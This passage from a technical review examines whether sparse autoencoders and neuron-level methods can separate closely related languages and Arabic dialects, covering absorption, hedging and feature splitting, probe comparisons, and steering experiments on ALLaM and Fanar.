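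The neurons that still respond when the text is shuffled also affect the model's output. Zeroing them in Llama 3.2 1B multiplied the perplexity of Hindi text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by 2.79. Zeroing the neurons that responded only to unshuffled Hindi multiplied it by 1.08, about the same as zeroing random neurons.

Some neurons, however, responded to both the native-script and the romanised versions, and linear probes recovered a language's family, grammar and sound system best from these neurons. Models therefore also represent languages more abstractly, but a method that looks for the most language-specific units will mostly find units that depend on script.

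Egyptian and Levantine Arabic share a script, so a latent that separates them must respond to something else, which could be spelling. Swedish uses "ä" and "ö" where Danish uses "æ" and "ø", and some of the neurons that respond to only one of the two languages might respond only to those letters. An "Egyptian" latent might even respond to individual writers' spelling habits, as a probe might.

### Formality and topic

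Style is another possible confound. Among the English latents that Andrylie and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one responds most strongly to conversation and narrative, and another to formal or factual writing. Some of their latents for other languages are tied to content. Two Korean latents respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Portuguese one responds to the word "Brazil". A language model wrote these descriptions from the examples that activated each latent most strongly, so they may miss weaker responses.

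Informality can also be common to several languages. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word is either slang or literal, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" and in a sentence about a fire in London. For every latent in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they computed

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

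and listed the 100 highest-scoring latents per language. Nine latents in layer 9 and ten in layer 20 were on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. Most of the listed latents were on only one language's list, so the shared group is a small part of how the model represents slang.

Adding the shared directions from layer 20 to the residual stream made the output less formal in all nine languages tested, including six that were not used to find the latents. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. A language model rated the formality, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

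The shared latents may respond to more than informality. Some could respond to enthusiasm, since "fire" is praise as slang but usually describes something bad when used literally. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate register from meaning.

They didn't test dialects, but their findings imply that a latent active on Egyptian posts and inactive on news in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) could be responding to informality rather than to Egyptian Arabic. If so, it should also respond to Levantine posts. Comparing Egyptian with Levantine text of equal formality removes this confound. The confound remains in comparisons with MSA, even when the sentences have the same meaning, because choosing MSA itself makes a sentence more formal.

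### The missing evidence on dialects

Researchers have looked for Arabic dialect neurons to use for steering, but a brief search found no study that tests sparse autoencoder latents on dialect-labeled text. For now, the best evidence comes from related languages.

Swedish and Danish share most of their language-specific units, which suggests that Egyptian and Levantine would share many of their most Arabic-specific units. Some latents might still separate the dialects, as some do for Spanish and Portuguese, but those are standardised languages with far more training text than most dialects. The autoencoders that Deng and colleagues used were also not trained on curated multilingual data. An autoencoder trained on little dialect text may have merged the dialects or absorbed the difference into other latents.

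The parallel sentences in the MADAR corpus would allow a fairly simple test. Researchers could look for latents that are much more active in Cairo sentences than in their Beirut translations. Comparing translations would also largely control for formality. After checking these latents on text by new writers, researchers could ablate them and see whether the model's predictions get worse for Egyptian but not for Levantine.

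## How sparse autoencoders merge, split or hide close concepts

A sparse autoencoder can lack a latent for Egyptian Arabic even if the language model separates Egyptian from the other dialects. Nothing in the autoencoder's training loss refers to concepts. The loss, as before, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

with a reconstruction term followed by a sparsity term. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity term but allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, which also favours solutions with few active latents.

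Training on this loss can distort closely related concepts in three ways:

| Effect | What happens | Main cause | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | Both terms together | Larger dictionaries |
| Absorption | A general latent goes silent where a specific one is active | Sparsity term | Larger dictionaries |
| Hedging | One latent mixes correlated features | Reconstruction term | Smaller dictionaries |

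### Feature splitting

In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and those starting with capital "L". They detect such splits by training a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, adding the second latent made the probe much more accurate. A split could even help dialect research if a small dictionary had one Arabic latent and a larger one had separate latents for Egyptian and Levantine.

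But a dictionary can also split a concept that has no parts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues, who used data from two round clouds of points. They found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 small, they found a two-way distinction, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

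If this happened to Egyptian Arabic, no single latent would appear to represent the dialect, although ten or twenty together might cover it. Two latents that respond to different Egyptian sentences aren't evidence that the model distinguishes two kinds of Egyptian.

### Absorption

Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal directions of length 1 that stand for "Arabic" and "Egyptian". Suppose that 30% of hidden states contain f₁ alone, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct all of these states perfectly in more than one way.

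The obvious way is to have one latent with direction f₁ and another with direction f₂. Both are active on Egyptian text, so the average total activation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. If the second latent instead has direction f₁ + f₂, it can reconstruct Egyptian text by itself. The Arabic latent is then inactive on that text, and the average falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If all directions must have length 1, the second latent needs an activation of √2 and the average is 0.44, still lower than 0.5.

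Both solutions give perfect reconstruction, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Its "Arabic" latent means "Arabic but not Egyptian". Shi and colleagues give a general version of the argument, in which the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. They note that this doesn't prove the end point is the best possible solution.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in a real dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looked for latents that track those letters. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only slightly similar to that of a linear probe for "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12). But it was about five times as active as the S latent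 usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but the ablation had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

Researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, hundreds in all. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

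Absorption may not need a strict hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, re-examined the spelling task in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, the S latent missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding". Almost none of the absorbing latents responded only to tokens that began with their letter, and about half of the tokens they responded to began with other letters.

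Egyptian and Levantine are subcategories of Arabic, so a latent for either dialect could absorb the Arabic direction. If both did, no latent would be active on both dialects, and the dictionary would hide what they share. If absorption also occurs between concepts that only overlap, a sentence that is valid in both dialects might activate just one of the two latents. Similarly, with near-synonyms, a latent for "thin" might not activate on "slim" or "skinny" because each word has its own latent.

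Such gaps can cause errors in searches for language-specific latents. LangFIR, for example, keeps only latents that are active in all 100 of its sample sentences, so it could discard a general Arabic latent that has gaps.

### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem. Suppose that the dictionary in the Arabic example has only one latent, a unit vector l. The autoencoder is tied, meaning that it uses the same weights to encode and decode, and it has no bias or sparsity penalty. Its reconstruction is then

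x̂ = (l · x) l

and the average squared error is

E‖x‖² − lᵀMl

where E stands for the average over all hidden states and M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. In the coordinates f₁ and f₂,

M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The entries on the diagonal are the shares of hidden states that contain "Arabic" (0.4) and "Egyptian" (0.1). The other two entries are the share that contains both. The error is lowest when lᵀMl is highest, which happens when l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is

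μ = (0.5 + √(0.5² − 4 × 0.03)) / 2 ≈ 0.430

If the eigenvector is proportional to f₁ + r f₂, the first row of M gives 0.4 + 0.1r = μ, so r ≈ 0.30. Training therefore converges to about f₁ + 0.30 f₂, scaled to length 1. The average error is then 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a pure Arabic latent. The "Arabic" latent is now 30% more active on Egyptian text than on other Arabic text. If Egyptian made up three quarters of the Arabic text instead of one quarter, r would be 0.85.

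Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the effect in *Feature Hedging*. They plotted the loss for the same frequencies and found its minimum between f₁ and f₁ + f₂. A sparsity penalty did not move the minimum, because every Egyptian text already activates the Arabic latent, and adding some of f₂ doesn't make the latent active more often.

They also trained small autoencoders with a single latent. When f₁ was present in 25% of inputs and f₂ in 20% of those, the latent's f₂ component was about a quarter the size of its f₁ component, close to the 0.24 given by the eigenvector calculation for these frequencies. When the features were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one.

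The last case, in which f₂ was less likely when f₁ was present, is closest to sister dialects, since a text is usually in only one of them. The latent then learned f₁ *minus* some of f₂, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not fix this. In a dictionary too small to include a Levantine latent, an Egyptian latent could come to represent "Egyptian and not Levantine". A researcher might wrongly conclude that the language model represents one dialect by contrast with the other, when the autoencoder introduced the contrast.

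With a second latent, the autoencoders learned both features correctly, whether the features were positively or negatively correlated. But when one feature is nested within the other, as Egyptian Arabic is within Arabic, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### Measuring hedging in Gemma 2 2B

In a real model the true features are unknown, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measure hedging indirectly. They take a trained dictionary, make a copy with 64 extra latents and train both versions further on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that component. With L old latents, the hedging degree is

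h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

where δᵢ is the difference between latent i's direction in the extended and unextended dictionaries. P_new keeps only the part of that difference that lies along the new latents' directions. P_rand does the same for 64 random directions, to subtract what noise would produce. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes a general latent's encoder weights and leaves its decoder direction alone.

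Researchers measured hedging in dictionaries with between 128 and 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far more severe at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as dictionaries grew, but didn't reach zero at any size tested. The researchers didn't test larger dictionaries or models with more than about two billion parameters.

Adding a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192 produced one that responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

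Shi and colleagues point out that a model can itself merge correlated features, as the toy networks did with "December" and "Christmas". A latent that mixes those features then describes the model correctly, even if it doesn't match a human list of concepts. An "Arabic" latent that leans toward Egyptian Arabic could therefore result either from the dictionary's size or from how the model itself represents Arabic, since one dialect may be more common than the others in its training text.

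### Nested dictionaries

A matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to prevent absorption. It contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the hidden state without the latents outside it. The loss is

Σₘ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. In the standard version, every weight βₘ is 1. If the Arabic latent is in the smallest dictionary and the Egyptian one is not, the Arabic latent can't go silent on Egyptian text without harming the smallest dictionary's reconstruction.

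The smallest dictionary in a matryoshka autoencoder has few latents, so it hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder weights and absorption subtracts it, so they adjusted the weights βₘ to make the two effects cancel. In a toy problem with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result.

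On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This version beat both the standard matryoshka and an ordinary autoencoder on three measures: feature splitting, probing with a few latents, and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether ablating a concept's latents affects only that concept. The third result is now weak evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard benchmarks and advised against using that measure. The researchers don't expect one set of weights to cancel both effects for every concept.

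*C²R* (2026) takes another approach and adds a penalty for spreading one feature over several latents, to limit both splitting and absorption.

### Why separability matters

Even a dictionary of the right size can separate concepts only if the arrangement of their hidden states suits its encoder. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. Each ReLU or JumpReLU latent can draw only one flat boundary. These latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a cluster that such a boundary could isolate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

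SpaDE, a new type of sparse autoencoder which the researchers designed for such cases, scored 1 on both. It activates latents according to their distance from the hidden state instead of their direction. It also did well on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on an image model, but the paper includes no tests on a large language model. The researchers don't claim it is always the best choice.

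Zhang, Lin and colleagues work out exactly when ReLU latents can isolate a concept. The answer depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of its points and every straight line between them. A single latent can isolate the concept if and only if this hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. Several latents can isolate it by all being active together if and only if its hull contains no points from outside the concept.

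In the earlier example of three dialects at −1, 0 and +1 along a line, no single ReLU latent can isolate the middle dialect, but two together can. If one is active above −0.5 and the other below +0.5, both are active only for the middle dialect. Each responds to two dialects, so it would look useless alone. If Levantine hidden states were scattered among the Egyptian ones, no such combination could isolate Egyptian.

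These theorems describe what suitable weights could do, but training may not produce such weights. In an artificial dataset, the best single ReLU latent for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. The gain was much smaller on sentences from Yelp reviews, where three latents raised the F1 for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590.

The spelling task also shows how latents in a language model can represent nested categories, such as words starting with "w" and words starting with "wa". For each category, the researchers took the latents active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one with the fewest active tokens overall. Out of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% had a narrower latent nested inside a broader one, and in 39% both categories had the same latent. First letters differ greatly from dialects, but the result is a reason not to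 expect an Egyptian latent nested inside an Arabic one.

Two concepts can also be easy to separate even when the difference between them is too small to affect the loss much. In the earlier example, two dialects had average hidden states c + d and c − d, where c had length 10 and d had length 1. A dictionary that reconstructed both as c would lose only 1/101 of their squared length, less than 1%. Yet a probe along d identified the dialect correctly about 98% of the time when the noise was low. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has kept the difference between two close concepts.

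### Sparse features compared with probes

If these problems matter in practice, a probe trained on the original hidden states should beat one trained on latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the hidden states.

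To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested what a practitioner would gain from having sparse features as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with sparse probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe did best on validation in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance.

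Researchers had expected sparse features to help more in difficult conditions, but found no meaningful average gain when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, sparse probes also did worse on average than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. Overall, sparse probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse probes could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

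A latent can detect a concept in one language but miss it in another, a failure especially relevant to language varieties. A latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. Similarly, a latent for "breakfast" might respond to the Modern Standard Arabic word but not to Gulf *riyooq*, even if the model represents both words as having the same meaning.

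Another result is more encouraging for dialect work, where many labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. A single latent matched the vote about as often as the trained probes did overall. It did considerably better than an ordinary probe on the disputed examples, perhaps because the autoencoder was trained without the labels. This result comes from only one dataset, and sparse probes had no general advantage when the researchers flipped labels at random.

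Other comparisons also favour probes. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a test of whether individual latents capture properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The survey also covers a study of 500 concepts in two Gemma models, in which five supervised methods detected the concepts better than latents did.

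Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these tests all start from a known concept with labelled examples. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline. They suggest that sparse autoencoders do poorly on known concepts because the encoder loses some of the information in the hidden state, and a latent can use only what remains. They also mention increasingly positive results on known concepts, so the gap may narrow.

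A probe is a better tool than a sparse autoencoder when the categories are already known, as when testing whether layer 12 separates Egyptian from Levantine Arabic. A sparse autoencoder could then help explain the result, for example by showing that the apparent dialect signal comes from one writer's spelling.

### Interpreting a missing latent

Failing to find a latent for a dialect, or for the difference between two synonyms, is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from physics. A linear probe on the model's hidden states could predict how large the error in a particle's estimated direction would be, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for the same property.

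Sparse autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare dialects. Shi and colleagues report that, in experiments on artificial data, dictionaries recovered frequent features better than rare ones. If an autoencoder's training text contained little Levantine Arabic, a latent for that dialect would have reduced the loss very little, however well the language model had learned to distinguish it.

When no single latent separates two dialects, researchers could narrow down the cause by training a linear probe on each of the hidden states x, the reconstructions x̂ and the errors x − x̂. If the probe separates the dialects in x but not in x̂, the autoencoder has lost the distinction, though the errors may still contain it. If the probe also succeeds on x̂, the latents together contain the distinction. Only failure on x suggests that the model doesn't separate the dialects, and even then the sentences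 may lack dialect cues or the boundary may be curved.

Finding a latent that looks Egyptian isn't conclusive either. It may lean towards one dialect because of hedging, and a plausible description of it is only weak evidence. In a control cited by Shi and colleagues, dictionaries with parts left at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict activations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The latent would therefore still need testing on new writers and on Levantine text.

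## Steering experiments on dialects

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing how a model encodes an Arabic dialect changes the model's output. Adding a steering vector usually made the output more dialectal. Amplifying dialect neurons helped less, and it failed completely when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

### Neurons and vectors in two Arabic models

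The experiments used ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, two instruction-tuned models built mainly for Arabic. The MADAR corpus supplied 12,000 pairs of dialect and MSA sentences for each of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut and Doha, and 2,000 for each of Riyadh and Aleppo.

To find dialect neurons, the researchers used LAPE, the entropy score that picks out neurons active mainly in one or a few varieties. They then rescaled the activation a of each selected neuron while the model was generating text:

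ã = λa

Here λ is above 1 for the target dialect's neurons. Setting it below 1 suppresses the neurons of MSA and other dialects, but this brought no consistent benefit. The final version only amplified the target dialect's neurons, doubling their activations in ALLaM and quadrupling them in Fanar. Larger factors made the text less fluent and less coherent.

The steering vector v is the usual average difference, here between dialect and MSA hidden states at one layer. During generation, the hidden state h at that layer becomes

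h′ = h + αv

The researchers put each sentence where the model's answer would go, so that the vector would reflect the model's state while it answers in the dialect. Computing the vector took little data. In a test with Cairo sentences, 1,000 pairs gave roughly the right direction, and 4,000 gave almost the same direction as 12,000.

Elozeiri and colleagues used Egyptian and Moroccan to tune the layer, the strength α and the number of tokens to steer. In Fanar, steering worked best in layers 19 to 24 of 42. In ALLaM, which has 32 layers, the automatic dialect score kept rising towards the last layers, but ratings from a language model that judged the texts did not improve correspondingly, so the researchers relied on those ratings. Their final settings used layers 19 to 23 and strengths from 1 to 3. For Saudi and Syrian, they used a default of layer 20 and strength 2.

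The experiments steered only the first 30 tokens of each answer. ALLaM needed no more than 10 to 20 steered tokens before it continued in the dialect without further steering. Fanar became more dialectal with longer steering, but its Moroccan text got worse.

### The ADI2 score

The automatic dialect score comes from Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, a set of tests for Arabic dialects in language models. ADI2 multiplies the outputs of two classifiers:

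ADI2(y) = D(y) × P(C | y)

D(y) is the dialectness of a text y, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for pure dialect of any kind. P(C | y) is the probability that the text comes from the target country C. A text with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 60% probability of being Egyptian scores 0.48. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes a later shared task that used the same score.

Because neighbouring dialects overlap, Robinson and colleagues also define a regional version, macro-ADI2, which adds up the probabilities of all the countries in the region:

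macro-ADI2(y) = D(y) × Σ P(C′ | y), for every country C′ in the region

Suppose a fully dialectal sentence is equally natural in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine, and the classifier gives each country 25%. The sentence scores only 0.25 as Syrian but 1 as Levantine. A low country score can therefore mean that the sentence is valid in several countries.

A low ADI2 score usually means that the model wrote in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) rather than another dialect. When Robinson and colleagues tested nine models, ADI2 correlated with dialectness alone at 0.91 for prompts in dialect and 0.99 for English prompts that asked for a dialect.

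### Results with dialect prompts

In the main experiment, the prompts were in the target dialect and the model was supposed to answer in kind. There were 300 prompts per dialect, made from travel phrases, encyclopedia text and song lyrics. As a comparison, the researchers also tried a system message that simply asked for the dialect. These are the ADI2 scores:

| Model | Method | Egyptian | Moroccan | Saudi | Syrian |
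|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | Unsteered | 0.306 | 0.168 | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| ALLaM | Neurons | 0.468 | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| ALLaM | Vector | 0.512 | 0.310 | 0.124 | 0.156 |
| ALLaM | Asked | 0.631 | 0.518 | 0.194 | 0.260 |
| Fanar | Unsteered | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Fanar | Neurons | 0.119 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Fanar | Vector | 0.384 | 0.410 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Fanar | Asked | 0.383 | 0.345 | 0.028 | 0.158 |

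Steering with the vector worked better than no steering in every case, but with ALLaM, asking for the dialect always worked better. With Fanar, steering worked as well as asking in Egyptian and better in Moroccan. In practice, steering is therefore useful mainly for a model that doesn't follow the request well. The results also show that a single direction inside the model can control how dialectal the text is.

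Steering with vectors scores much higher than steering with neurons in Fanar, but only slightly higher in ALLaM for Egyptian and Moroccan. Some test prompts came from MADAR, which was also the source of the data for the vectors, so the researchers repeated the evaluation without those prompts. Neurons then scored higher than the vector for Egyptian in ALLaM (0.470 against 0.429), but vectors still scored higher in the other seven combinations of model and dialect.

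ADI2 also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. When asked to rephrase a Moroccan request for a discount, ALLaM with the steering vector answered in good Moroccan but repeated the sentence almost word for word instead of rephrasing it.

Saudi scores were the weakest for both models. Elozeiri and colleagues note that their weakest results came from the dialects with the fewest sentence pairs, but judging by the Cairo test, 2,000 pairs should be nearly enough. In another experiment, with MSA prompts, ALLaM's Qatari vector also did poorly, though it was made from 12,000 pairs. Its Lebanese vector did about as well as its Syrian one despite being made from six times as much data. The untuned layer and strength may have contributed, as may the classifier, since ALLaM scored only 0.194 even with an explicit request.

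### Human ratings

Two annotators per dialect rated the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. The table shows their average ratings without steering and with the vector:

| Model and dialect | Dialect authenticity | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 → 4.3 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 3.7 → 3.9 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 → 3.8 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.4 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 → 3.4 | 4.9 → 4.9 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
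| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 → 4.0 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 → 3.4 | 4.8 → 4.3 | 4.6 → 3.9 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 2.2 | 3.7 → 2.5 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 → 1.1 | 4.9 → 4.8 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 4.4 | 4.6 → 4.1 |

ALLaM's Saudi output improved much more than its ADI2 score of 0.124 suggests. Fanar's did not improve, so the Saudi vector did fail for that model.

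Steering made Fanar's Moroccan output more authentic, but its fluency and coherence fell so far that the average of the three human ratings dropped from 3.0 to 2.7. The language model judge's average rose from 2.9 to 4.1. Across the study, the judge's ratings agreed well with human ratings on authenticity (a weighted kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on coherence (0.28) and fluency (0.14), so they are weak evidence that steering preserves quality. Fanar's Egyptian and Syrian texts also lost some fluency and coherence, though their gains in authenticity were larger.

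Neuron steering also helped in some cases. It raised ALLaM's authenticity score in Egyptian Arabic from 2.9 to 3.4, and the annotators found the text more fluent and coherent than text produced with the steering vector. In Saudi Arabic, authenticity fell slightly in both models.

### Prompts in MSA

A prompt in Egyptian gives the model Egyptian words to imitate. To remove this cue, Elozeiri and colleagues steered the answers to 300 MSA prompts. Neuron steering had no effect, with an ADI2 of zero. The steering vector still worked in ALLaM, which scored 0.215 for Egyptian and 0.293 for Moroccan, but only 0.046 for Saudi. Fanar scored 0.059 for Egyptian, 0.102 for Moroccan and 0.000 for Saudi.

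The researchers conclude that sparse neurons can reinforce a dialect but can't induce one. However, their two methods differ in how they change activations as well as in how many neurons they involve. Neuron steering multiplies existing activations, so if an MSA prompt hardly activates the Egyptian neurons, there is little to amplify. The steering vector is added, so it works whatever the model's current state. Rahmanisa and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on language neurons by setting each neuron to its median activation in the target language. Doing the same with the Egyptian neurons would show whether the failure comes from the neurons or from the multiplication.

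The methods also act at different depths. In ALLaM, 69.5% of the dialect neurons are in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the model, whereas the vector is added around layer 20, so a dozen later layers can still process the change.

### How much of the dialect direction the neurons cover

The dialects share many more of their selected neurons with each other than with MSA. The average Jaccard similarity between the neurons of two dialects was 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 between those of a dialect and MSA. Aleppo and Beirut shared especially many neurons, as did Doha and Riyadh. This supports the expectation, based on Swedish and Danish, that close varieties share many of their most specific units.

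To compare the neurons with the steering vectors, the researchers measured how much of each dialect's vector lies in the space that the neurons' output weights span:

coverage = Σₗ ‖projection of vₗ onto the neurons' space‖² / Σₗ ‖vₗ‖²

where vₗ is the vector at layer l. The selected neurons make up less than 1% of all MLP neurons, and they cover between 5% (Riyadh in Fanar) and 21% (Cairo in ALLaM) of the direction.

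Those percentages sound more impressive than they are, because any set of neurons covers something. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 400 random directions cover about 400/4,096, or 10%, of any vector. Elozeiri and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer:

| Model and city | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Cairo | 20.6% | 11.5% |
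| ALLaM, Rabat | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| ALLaM, average of six cities | 15.0% | 11.4% |
| Fanar, Cairo | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Fanar, Riyadh | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Fanar, average of six cities | 7.5% | 4.2% |

The selected neurons covered more of the dialect direction than random neurons for all six cities in Fanar, but clearly did so only for Cairo and Beirut in ALLaM. On average, they covered just three to four percentage points more, so most of the dialect direction lies outside the neurons that look most dialect-specific. Neuron steering can use even less of the direction than these figures suggest, because it multiplies all the target neurons by the same factor and so can't combine their directions in the best way.

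Low coverage doesn't show how much the model depends on these neurons, though. The small part of the steering vector that they cover could have a large effect on the output, and much of the rest could have none. Ablating the neurons, or steering with only the part of the vector they cover, would test this more directly.

### A specific dialect or just less formality

Every vector in the study points away from MSA, so all of them should share a component that means "less formal" or "not MSA". With dialect prompts, this component alone could raise ADI2, because the model can take the specific dialect from the prompt.

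The ratio of ADI2 to macro-ADI2 helps to separate the two. Dialectness appears in both scores and cancels out for any single text, leaving the target country's share of the probability for its region. Dividing ALLaM's average scores gives approximately:

| Dialect | Unsteered | Vector | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Moroccan | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Saudi | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
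| Syrian | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Steering hardly changed these shares. It made the answers to Syrian prompts more dialectal and more recognisably Levantine, with the regional score rising from 0.252 to 0.407, but it did not make them more Syrian relative to the neighbouring dialects. The high shares for Egyptian are not very informative, because its region, the Nile Valley, contains only Egypt and Sudan.

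The vectors can't be changing only formality, however. With the same MSA prompts, the judge rated ALLaM's text 4.1 out of 5 for authenticity as Egyptian when one vector was used and 4.0 as Moroccan when another was. A single informal style couldn't score so well as both. The regional scores also support this. For any one set of texts, the scores for the four regions can add up to at most 1, because neither dialectness nor the total probability can exceed 1. ALLaM's scores with the Egyptian, Moroccan, Lebanese and Qatari vectors add up to 1.02, so the vectors must have produced different kinds of text. Fanar's scores are too low to support the same conclusion.

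The average hidden states that the vectors come from also differ by region. In a two-dimensional map of ten cities at layer 16, Beirut lay near Aleppo, Riyadh near Jeddah, and Rabat near Tunis.

ALLaM's vectors therefore seem to encode a region as well as a move away from MSA, but nothing yet shows that they encode the difference between two dialects of the same region. Subtracting one dialect's vector from another's would isolate that difference, since the MSA averages cancel when both vectors use the same sentences:

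v(Beirut) − v(Aleppo) = mean(h over Beirut) − mean(h over Aleppo)

If adding this vector made Levantine text more Lebanese and less Syrian, that would be much better evidence that the model can control near-identical dialects separately.

### African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies steering to models' bias, a tendency to favor standard American English when continuing a text in African American English (AAE, the variety Yang calls AAVE). The researchers tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters: Phi-3, Phi-4, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.1 70B. They had a language model translate 17,479 real tweets into standard English and then back into AAE.

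Their audit asks whether a model assigns the same sentiment to a tweet in both varieties. A change of label could come from a poor translation instead of the dialect, so the measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), counts only tweets whose label survives the round trip:

cDGI = P(label of AAE = label of standard | label of AAE = label of back-translated AAE)

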